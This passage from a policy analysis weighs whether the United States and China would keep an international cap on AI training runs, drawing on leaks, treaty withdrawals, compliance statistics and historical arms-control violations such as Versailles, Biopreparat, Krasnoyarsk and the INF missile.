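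People inside a classified programme can lawfully complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but giving secrets to a newspaper can be a crime. The newspaper itself faces much less legal risk. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and courts have very rarely stopped publication since. A leak therefore requires someone willing to risk prison, but once a newspaper has the material, the government can do little to contain it.

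Congress can demand documents and testimony, and does so more readily when the president's opponents control it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies, chip sales and surveillance. But an intelligence committee that finds a secret programme usually cannot tell the public. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress.

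Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, describes how courts, journalists, researchers and campaign groups all influence AI policy in the United States, while the Chinese government has dismantled the independent organisations that could turn private concern into public pressure. China has no equivalent of the American checks, which supports the view that violations are more likely to come to light in the United States. But a violation exposed after five years may already have served its purpose.

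### Germ research before September 2001

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret research close to the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty allows work on germs for protective purposes but bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs in war.

In a project called Clear Vision, which started in 1997, the CIA built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, with no live agent inside. In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon team working on Project Bacchus built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The team produced only harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

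The oldest project stayed secret for about four years and the germ factory for roughly two. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether copying the bomb was legal. The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations to the treaty's other members.

The article had very little effect. The Bush administration insisted that all the work was defensive and legal, and said it still planned to make the anthrax strain. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article appeared, and then letters containing anthrax killed five people, which made biodefence far more popular. No court examined the projects, and neither did international inspectors, because the convention has none. The administration had rejected a draft agreement in July that would have created some.

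The projects may well have been lawful and gave the United States no new weapon, so they are weak evidence that Washington cheats. They are better evidence that domestic checks are weak, because the government settled a doubtful legal question in its own favour, in secret, and faced almost no consequences when the press found out. If American satellites had spotted a Chinese team testing a Soviet-designed germ bomb, Washington would hardly have accepted that the purpose was defensive.

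### Surveillance before June 2013

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, and to collect records of domestic phone calls in bulk. The *New York Times* exposed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year because the government asked it not to publish. *USA Today* reported on the phone records in May 2006. That month a secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance approved the bulk collection under a broad reading of a counterterrorism law, and the programme continued.

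Members of the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was untrue, but he could not lawfully say why. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists, and the *Guardian* published a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records.

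When Snowden leaked the documents, the phone-records programme had been running for more than eleven years, seven of them after a national newspaper had described it. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so the leaked order immediately gave it the proof of injury that the plaintiffs in the Amnesty case had lacked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale. The next month Congress passed a law that ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in November. The Justice Department had charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he stayed in Russia.

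Other surveillance Edward Snowden exposed went on. One important authority, which covers foreigners' communications through American companies, lapsed only in June 2026, when Congress deadlocked over renewing it. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that agencies were expected to continue the surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027.

The programme broke domestic law but no treaty, so the case is more direct evidence about American institutions than about American promises to other states. Courts and Congress stopped an unlawful secret programme, but only after a contractor had broken the law to reveal it. For years before that, legislators knew what the NSA was doing and did not stop it, and judges had approved it. This record is hard to reconcile with Dodge's claim that checks and balances all but rule out deliberate American cheating.

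When readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a possible AI pause, one cited the Snowden disclosures as a reason to expect an American intelligence or military agency to break it in secret. Another, who had assumed that only China would cheat, replied that if both governments planned to cheat, both would have reason to negotiate weak monitoring.

A secret AI programme would differ from both cases in scale. A training run at the cap would occupy nearly 40,000 chips for three months, and many suppliers, builders and engineers would know something about it. That should make a leak more likely than it was for a handful of model bombs. But the phone-records programme also needed large companies and many staff, and it lasted more than forty times as long as the training run would.

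### The freedom to leave openly

An American president who finds an agreement too restrictive can usually withdraw from it openly instead of breaking it in secret. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. During the twentieth century, presidents increasingly ended treaties on their own, and courts have declined to stop them. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan while recognising the government in Beijing, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had acted lawfully. In 2002 a federal judge likewise dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

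| Agreement | Form | US exit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Senate treaty | June 2002 | Six months |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | May 2018 | None |
| Open Skies Treaty | Senate treaty | November 2020 | Six months |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | November 2020; January 2026 | One year each time |

President Bush left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences that it prohibited. President Trump left the Iran deal although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. The effect of elections is clearest in the Paris Agreement on climate change, which Trump left, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it.

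The most revealing example of legal limits is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Congress had required the president to give it at least 120 days' notice before leaving the treaty, but the administration did not. In September 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because Congress cannot restrict a president's power to leave a treaty.

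Two years earlier the same office had taken a different view of agreements that Congress approves by ordinary legislation, reasoning that the president can leave one unless the statute that authorised it restricts withdrawal. By the executive branch's own account, an AI agreement approved by statute might therefore be harder for a president to leave than a Senate treaty. A statutory cap on companies would also normally remain law after a withdrawal until Congress repealed it, although a president who opposed the cap could enforce it weakly.

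### Why Beijing may doubt an American promise

These exits have affected China directly. It was a party to the Iran deal, under which the United States lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil sales. After Trump restored them, the United States penalised Zhuhai Zhenrong, a Chinese state-linked oil trader, in 2019 for buying Iranian oil, which it had been free to do under the deal.

China has an older grievance over US arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce these sales gradually. They continue today, and Beijing regards this as a broken promise. Washington treats the communiqué as a statement of policy that depended on China's peaceful approach to Taiwan. Both governments can cite the text for their reading, which is a common risk with political commitments.

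Two recent US actions on technology broke no agreement, but they give Chinese officials little reason to think that cooperating on AI would protect them from further pressure. In May 2025, a day after the two countries announced a tariff truce in Geneva, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export rules. China's commerce ministry complained that the warning undermined the truce, although the truce did not cover export controls. The new chip restrictions then came on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting.

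Critics of AI agreements can fairly answer some of this by saying that leaving a treaty as its terms allow is not cheating. The United States usually withdraws openly, so China would know what had happened and could stop complying the same day. If the agreement required notice, China would also have months to prepare. In the earlier model of cheating, an open exit resembles a violation that the honest party detects, which harms that party far less than one it misses.

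The answer works less well when a party has given up something it cannot quickly recover. Before the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran had shipped out about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium and filled a reactor core with concrete. An AI agreement might require China to dismantle data centres or show foreign inspectors how its chip clusters work, and advance notice would not restore what it had lost. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so American companies could move faster if both sides were free to train larger models. The R Street Institute treats Japan's open departure from the naval treaties as a danger to the countries that stayed in, and Chinese negotiators could make the same argument about an American withdrawal.

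## Do democracies keep international agreements better than autocracies?

Statistical studies show at most a modest advantage for democracies. In a leading study of monetary agreements, governments with a strong rule of law kept their promises better, but democracy made no difference. Studies of military alliances disagree about whether democracies keep their commitments better. Research on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not settled whether membership changes what states do, let alone whether democracies comply better.

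### Promises about money

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Acceptance is voluntary but irreversible. A government breaks the promise if it rations foreign currency, which is tempting when reserves run low.

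Simmons studied which of the governments that had accepted the rule restricted payments between 1982 and 1995. She measured democracy and the rule of law separately, because a country can hold free elections and still have weak courts. For the rule of law, she used a six-point scale that a political risk firm had designed for investors, with high scores for strong courts, sound institutions and orderly transfers of power. The two measures were only weakly correlated in her data (0.27).

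A country that scored 5.7 for the rule of law was 45 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than an otherwise similar country that scored 2.3. Democracy had no measurable effect, and in Simmons's earlier work on countries that had joined the Fund by 1980, democracies had a worse record than other countries. By 1997, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had never broken the rule against restricting payments, whereas Britain, France, Italy and Japan had each broken it in the previous thirty years.

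This gives critics of an AI agreement some support, since American courts are far more independent than Chinese ones. But Simmons thinks investors, rather than judges, enforced the rule. A government known for stable law had more to lose by frightening investors, and investors could see its restrictions because the IMF published every country's. Investors could not punish a secret AI training run this way.

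She also found that governments with more capable bureaucracies broke the rule more often, probably because rationing currency takes competent officials. Some poor countries may have complied only because they were unable to break it. If the United States or China complied with an AI limit, it would not be for that reason.

China accepted Article VIII in December 1996, too late to affect these results. Simmons does list it among recent adherents that had restrictions in place, along with more than forty others, including India and Poland. She did not check whether the Fund's board had temporarily approved a restriction, which would have made it legal, so she probably counted some lawful conduct as violations.

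### Promises to fight

Alliance promises are a closer comparison for limits that affect security, because keeping one can mean going to war. How often researchers find that states keep these promises depends heavily on what they count as a broken promise. Older work suggested that allies joined a partner's war only about 25 per cent of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances. If a treaty promises help only against Russia, a state that stays out of its partner's war with Italy has not broken the treaty.

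When researchers compared each ally's conduct with the text of its treaty, the estimated share of alliance commitments kept in war rose to about 75 per cent. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found that allies kept 50 per cent of their commitments overall, with 66 per cent kept before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, used detailed data to study which states broke their alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. Non-democratic states were more likely to do so, as the critics would expect. So were major powers, a group that now includes both the United States and China. States also broke commitments more often when their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. In AI, the balance between two countries could shift within a year. The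 study's main weakness here is that its data end before the People's Republic of China existed and include relatively few democracies.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite conclusion. They accept that democracies have longer-lasting alliances, but argue that an alliance can last without its members keeping their promises. Elections replace the leaders who made the promises. Most voters pay little attention to foreign policy, because following it takes time, so organised groups can push a government away from its commitments. Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether allies intervened in wars and found that democracies were less reliable.

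Intervention is an imperfect measure of whether allies keep their treaties because, as Leeds, Long and Mitchell pointed out, an ally that stays out of a war may have had no duty to fight. Both results could therefore be right. Democracies may keep to the letter of their treaties and still do less than their partners hoped. American companies could likewise keep to the letter of a cap on AI training while exploiting its loopholes.

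More recent work gives less weight to the type of government. Nieman and Gibler, describing their *Journal of Politics* article, say that the reliability of alliances depends on strategic circumstances rather than on democracy or shared values. On this view, democracies look reliable largely because they have had fewer opportunities and reasons to abandon an ally.

In a 2023 report, FFI, Norway's defence research institute, examined a finding that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since the Second World War. Yet most of those alliances have survived, and dozens of countries still plan their defence around them. Part of the explanation may be that studies of alliance reliability only count promises that a war has tested, which leaves out alliances that deter every attack.

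### The treaty against nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the nearest match to an AI limit that researchers have studied statistically. Most of its members promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

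In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from the attitudes of the states that join it. Even after adjusting for their estimate of each government's general willingness to join treaties, they found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises their two explanations: membership reveals information that gives governments more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics pushes governments to comply. No country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, though North Korea left and then tested one. The study's statistical finding is fragile because nearly every state is a member and very few have ever sought nuclear weapons.

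The formal record suggests that democracies keep the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty better than autocracies, but it does not prove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and all six were autocracies when the violations took place. However, the board does not treat every case alike. South Korea, by then a democracy, admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium to near weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in breach.

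The NPT also lets the United States and China keep their nuclear weapons, so their good standing under it does not show how either country would treat a limit on a technology it badly wanted.

### Why a good record may prove little

States tend to sign agreements that require what they already planned to do. Suppose 100 governments can join a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Sixty have no interest in a larger run, and all sixty sign. The other forty plan to exceed the cap. Ten of these sign anyway, perhaps to please an ally, and thirty stay out. All forty then exceed the cap.

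Of the 70 members, 60 comply (86 per cent), while none of the 30 outsiders stays below the cap. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the treaty works extremely well, although it has not changed any government's behaviour. The researcher could correct for some of this by comparing only countries with similar numbers of chips, but not for intentions that governments keep private.

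George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties have high compliance because they require little more than states would have done without them. An agreement that requires a real sacrifice also makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger enforcement. In the earlier model of cheating, with a penalty of 30, doubling the prize from 10 to 20 raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 25 to 40 per cent.

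Simmons estimated that an uncommitted government had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments a year after its last restriction, against 69 per cent for a committed government in the same economic position. She acknowledged that her model did not account for why some governments had committed themselves and others had not. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data using a method meant to remove the influence of both measurable and unobserved motives. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments, and that the treaty mostly attracted those already inclined to comply.

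Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that they still found an effect after matching committed countries with similar uncommitted ones. The disagreement is hard to resolve because each method relies on an assumption about motives that nobody can observe.

The same problem affects comparisons between democracies and autocracies. Treaties that get through the US Senate usually have broad support at home and are easier to keep. If democracies have a better record, that may only be because they are more careful about what they sign. They might be no more likely than an autocracy to keep to a limit that both found painful.

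### Who punishes a leader for a broken promise?

Even if statistics cannot isolate the effect of democracy, the proposed causes may still show whether it would help countries keep limits on AI. One is what political scientists call audience costs, the penalties leaders suffer at home when they go back on a public commitment. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain why a democracy's military threats might be more believable, since voters could remove a leader who backed down.

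Voters do not punish every broken promise. For *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about a president's trade policy and told some of them that it would violate an international agreement. This mattered mainly to people with no strong opinion on trade, and those who already favoured the policy did not much mind the violation. Americans who feared losing an AI race to China might similarly tolerate breaking an agreement to limit AI.

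Courts are another possible cause, although they have far less power over a classified American programme than over a company. A third is pressure from domestic groups. In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai argued that a government's compliance depends on which groups can influence its survival in office and which can find out what it is doing. She applied this to European acid rain agreements, where people harmed by pollution had reason to watch their governments.

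Dai's argument does not guarantee that a democracy will comply. AI companies know much more than voters about the size of training runs, and they have money to spend on politics. If the leading companies all wanted to exceed a cap, the best-informed groups would be pressing the government not to enforce it. But a company that obeyed the cap while a competitor cheated would have a motive to complain and some of the expertise needed to spot the violation. China has few independent groups left that could do this.

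In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that senior figures in many autocracies can remove a leader who backs down, which challenged the assumption that only democratic leaders face punishment. The risk of removal makes a leader's word credible only if these figures can coordinate against him, they disapprove of his backing down, and foreigners can see that he is at risk. She expected most single-party regimes to meet these conditions, but not personalist ones, where a leader controls the careers of everyone who might oppose him.

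Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by measuring how often the threatened state responded with force. States resisted threats from personalist regimes more often than threats from democracies, but they resisted threats from single-party regimes and democracies about equally often. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that many of the disputes in such data involve no real threat. When they looked only at explicit demands backed by threats, they found no advantage for democracies. Both studies are about threats, which are public, and apply to treaties only by analogy.

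China fitted Weeks's single-party type better in the 1980s than it does now. Party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Xi has since abolished the presidency's term limits, taken a third term as party leader and filled the top posts with allies. Susan Shirk, a scholar of Chinese politics, was already describing a return to personalistic rule in 2018. Other leaders may still be able to restrain Xi in private, but foreigners can hardly see any such restraint, so it does little to make his promises believable.

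Even a powerful party elite might not object to cheating. If Xi approved a secret training run that put China ahead, his colleagues would more likely praise him than remove him. Jessica Chen Weiss's work on nationalist protests in China suggests that the public can make it politically risky for leaders to give way to foreigners. That pressure could make it harder for Xi to accept a limit that seemed to come from the United States, but it would give him no reason to comply with one when he could cheat in secret.

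### From averages to a secret limit

Nearly all the violations in these studies were public. Importers notice when they cannot buy dollars, and an ally notices when no army arrives. Secret violations are recorded as compliance. If autocracies are better at hiding violations, the real gap between them and democracies is wider than the measured one. The critics have a fair point here, although no one can say how much wider the gap is.

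The stakes also differ. A government that avoids currency controls to keep investors' confidence may still break a limit on AI if it expects a decisive advantage. Reputation would then be a weak restraint on democracies and autocracies alike.

Whether the alliance figures favour signing depends on which one is used. In the earlier model, signing was worthwhile only if the chance that China would cheat was below 25 to 45 per cent, depending on the case. If China broke its promises as often as allies did in Leeds's data, about a quarter of the time, signing would be worthwhile in three of the four cases, and its benefits and harms would roughly balance in the fourth. At the 50 per cent rate in the longer series, signing would be a mistake in all four. Both rates describe promises to fight in wars, and neither is specific to China, to rivals or to secret violations. The statistics justify somewhat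 more initial confidence in a government with strong courts, but they are far too crude to show that China would break a particular AI limit or that the United States would keep it.

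## What happened when closed states signed arms limits?

Closed states have broken some arms limits and kept others. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for as long as it belonged to the treaty banning such weapons, yet between 1988 and 1991 it destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched. It generally kept the limits that foreign inspectors could check on the ground, but broke several that they could not. Critics of an AI agreement usually cite closed states' violations, some of which were enormous. However, Germany was a democracy when it began to rearm in secret, and Japan mostly left its naval treaties openly.

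### Germany under Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919 after losing the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and a general staff. The victors' inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. But according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), they had to work through a German liaison committee, whose first head was a Prussian general opposed to the treaty. The Germans almost always knew about "surprise" inspections beforehand. For most of 1923, Germany allowed hardly any inspections, in protest at the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr.

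The violations began almost at once. The army kept its general staff and renamed it the Troops Office. From 1925, designers from the arms company Krupp worked under a false name on tanks they called tractors. German engineers developed submarines in the Netherlands and other countries, and nearly a thousand German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base in the Soviet Union. Some of this work exploited a gap in the treaty, which did not forbid German companies from making weapons abroad.

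The victors knew about many of Germany's violations. In December 1924 their commission reported that Germany had rebuilt the general staff, was training extra volunteers and held too much military equipment. Two years later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told parliament about the violations, including the cooperation with Moscow. The inspectors left for good the following month. Threats to occupy German territory had produced results in the early 1920s, but Britain had since come to think the treaty too harsh, and France was losing the will to enforce it. Dodge quotes the British politician Philip Noel-Baker, who wrote that the inspection system did not fail but "was never enforced" after 1925.

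Germany was a democracy for the first thirteen years of the Versailles arms limits, so critics are wrong to cite its violations in that period as an example of a dictatorship's deceit. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this, although they conclude from their cases that authoritarian governments are more prone to violations. Germany had elections and an opposition press, but its courts helped keep the violations secret. In 1931 they sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article about the hidden air force.

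Hitler expanded the secret programme from 1933 and openly repudiated the military limits in March 1935. Britain responded three months later with a new agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. The agreement relied on declared tonnages, and Germany declared false ones, listing the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it was really 41,700. A British naval planner had written that the main safeguard against such cheating was the "good faith of the signatories". The British began to learn the truth only in 1941, when they questioned survivors after sinking the ship.

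Germany's violations in the 1920s added little to its military strength at the time, but they kept designers, pilots and officers in practice, and Hitler could build on their work. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument that a party that cheats keeps learning while an honest one stops.

### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Governments told one another the tonnage of each new ship, and naval attachés checked what they could.

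Japan was not clearly a closed state when it accepted these limits. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Prime Minister Hamaguchi's cabinet asked for 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers and settled for 60. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi a few months after the treaty, and military leaders gained control of policy over the next decade.

Dodge groups Japan with Germany as a violator, and some Japanese ships did exceed the limits. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, says the *Mogami*-class cruisers were probably the worst offenders on tonnage. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons, but they were considerably heavier. Democracies also stretched the rules. The United States declared two aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons each by leaving out 3,000 tons of extra protection on each ship.

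But Japan freed itself to build a much larger fleet by leaving the treaty openly. In December 1934 its ambassador gave written notice ending the Washington treaty under the treaty's termination clause. In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which they refused to do. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, and pointed out that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936. *The Times* of London, quoted in British Official Wireless' *Naval Treaty*, called the move "universally foreseen".

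The United States therefore had two years' warning and made little use of it. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, partly blames the treaties because Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next agreement might scrap. He cites a historian's finding that American naval building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, instead blamed Congress and the president, backed by the public, for preventing the building of warships (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study by the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation for the US arms control agency, also stresses public opinion. Americans supported naval reduction so firmly that their negotiators could not credibly threaten Japan with a new building race.

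Japan also said publicly that it did not want such a race. After its delegates walked out of further talks in January 1936, a spokesman quoted in the newspaper report *Japan Withdraws* said that it did not mean to build up to British and American levels. The following year, when treaties no longer limited the size of its ships, Japan secretly began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the old treaties would have allowed. Japan's head start was temporary. Costlow quotes a Japanese government document from September 1941 warning that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and this gave Japan a reason to attack soon.

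The case is good evidence that democracies can respond slowly even with plenty of notice, but it only weakly supports the claim that closed states cheat in secret.

### The Soviet germ programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is much better evidence of secret cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

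Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme at about the time the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. They set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000 people at its height.

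The first strong outside evidence came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States demanded an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible.

The Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for fourteen years before Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and a far larger network than Western intelligence had suspected.

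Britain and the United States complained privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their Soviet hosts hid equipment and gave false answers. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and supplied much more detail. Moscow faced no serious penalty, and Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

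It is hard to say what the Soviet Union gained. Its weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people, but it never used them in war and could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having.

In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek also writes that the Soviet scientists assumed the Americans were hiding a programme too, although President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. Alibek changed his mind after he toured American sites in December 1991. Secrecy hid the Soviet violation, and without visits of this kind it also meant that each side could go on believing the other was cheating.

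### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because large radars further inland could help guide a defence of the whole country. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory.

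Each side used its own satellites to check whether the other was complying with the treaty. Analysts estimated that construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so even a project this large went unnoticed for a year or more. Koch and colleagues suggest that American intelligence had little reason to search that region.

Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its design was unsuited to that. Former officials later said that it was meant to close a gap in early-warning coverage. A legal site further north, at Norilsk, would have cost much more because it was on permafrost. Soviet officials knew that the cheaper site broke the treaty and expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials suspected preparations for a nationwide missile defence, and the evidence has never settled whether they were right.

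The Reagan administration insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and rejected every compromise, but it did little else about the radar specifically. In March 1987 the president called compliance with old agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed a new one nine months later. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar. Koch and colleagues partly credit persistent American pressure, while Dodge attributes the change almost entirely to politics in Moscow. The radar never entered service, so the violation brought no military gain.

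### Missiles destroyed, and one built in secret

In December 1987 Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government handed over a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. They could return at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years. Up to 30 American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

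By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union, the closed state, had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 that the United States had destroyed.

In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria revealed that they held shorter-range SS-23 missiles, which the Soviet Union had supplied and had not mentioned during the INF Treaty negotiations. Moscow said that it had transferred them before the treaty and no longer owned them. Washington accused it of bad faith. Although there were few of these missiles compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty, the case shows that inspectors who check declared weapons can miss undeclared ones.

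The INF Treaty was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001, as the two sides had agreed. According to a 2018 account by the American director of national intelligence, Russia probably began developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. It disguised the tests by using an exception that let parties test missiles intended for ships or aircraft at longer ranges from a fixed launcher on land. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher at less than 500. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

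The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Dodge notes that Washington took another two years to convene the treaty's commission for such disputes, and that Russia meanwhile expanded the programme. Russia began deploying the missile around 2017, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Moscow denied throughout that the 9M729 could fly more than 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire cruise missiles. Unlike the radar, the 9M729 gave the violator a working weapon. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing it at his country.

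Koch and colleagues conclude that the INF inspections should have lasted longer. That may be right, but inspectors might still have missed the 9M729, because they could visit only declared sites and their only access to missile factories was the monitoring at the gates of Votkinsk and the plant in Utah. American intelligence discovered the violation without inspections.

### Counting warheads

While Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, it was complying with inspected limits on a much larger arsenal. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Both sides reached the limits by the deadline in December 2001. American teams carried out more than 600 inspections in Russia and other former Soviet republics over the treaty's life. Disputes about procedure continued to the end,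 but the US government found that Russia had kept to the central limits.

New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads, under somewhat different counting rules. Each side declared how many warheads every deployed missile carried. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, picked a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. A country that wanted to cheat could not know in advance which missile they would pick.

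Inspecting even a small sample of missiles makes such cheating risky. Suppose Russia put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing every overloaded missile in the first year, and so about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. Over three years, the chance of catching one rises to about 96 per cent. The calculation assumes that every overloaded missile is at a site the inspectors can visit.

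The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline. But it refused to let inspections resume in 2022, suspended the treaty in February 2023, and stayed outside the inspection system until the treaty expired in February 2026. A senior American official said in early 2023 that Washington saw no evidence of noncompliance. Dodge objects that evidence would be hard to get once Moscow had shut the inspectors out. Her objection gained some support in January 2025, when the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

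| Case | Outside checks | Start and discovery | Response | Advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany under Versailles | Inspectors until January 1927 | From 1920; many breaches known by 1924 | Threats of occupation, then little | Skills and designs for later rearmament |
| Japan's naval exit | Declared tonnages, no inspectors | Some overweight ships; open notice in 1934 | Slow American and British building | A temporary lead in shipbuilding |
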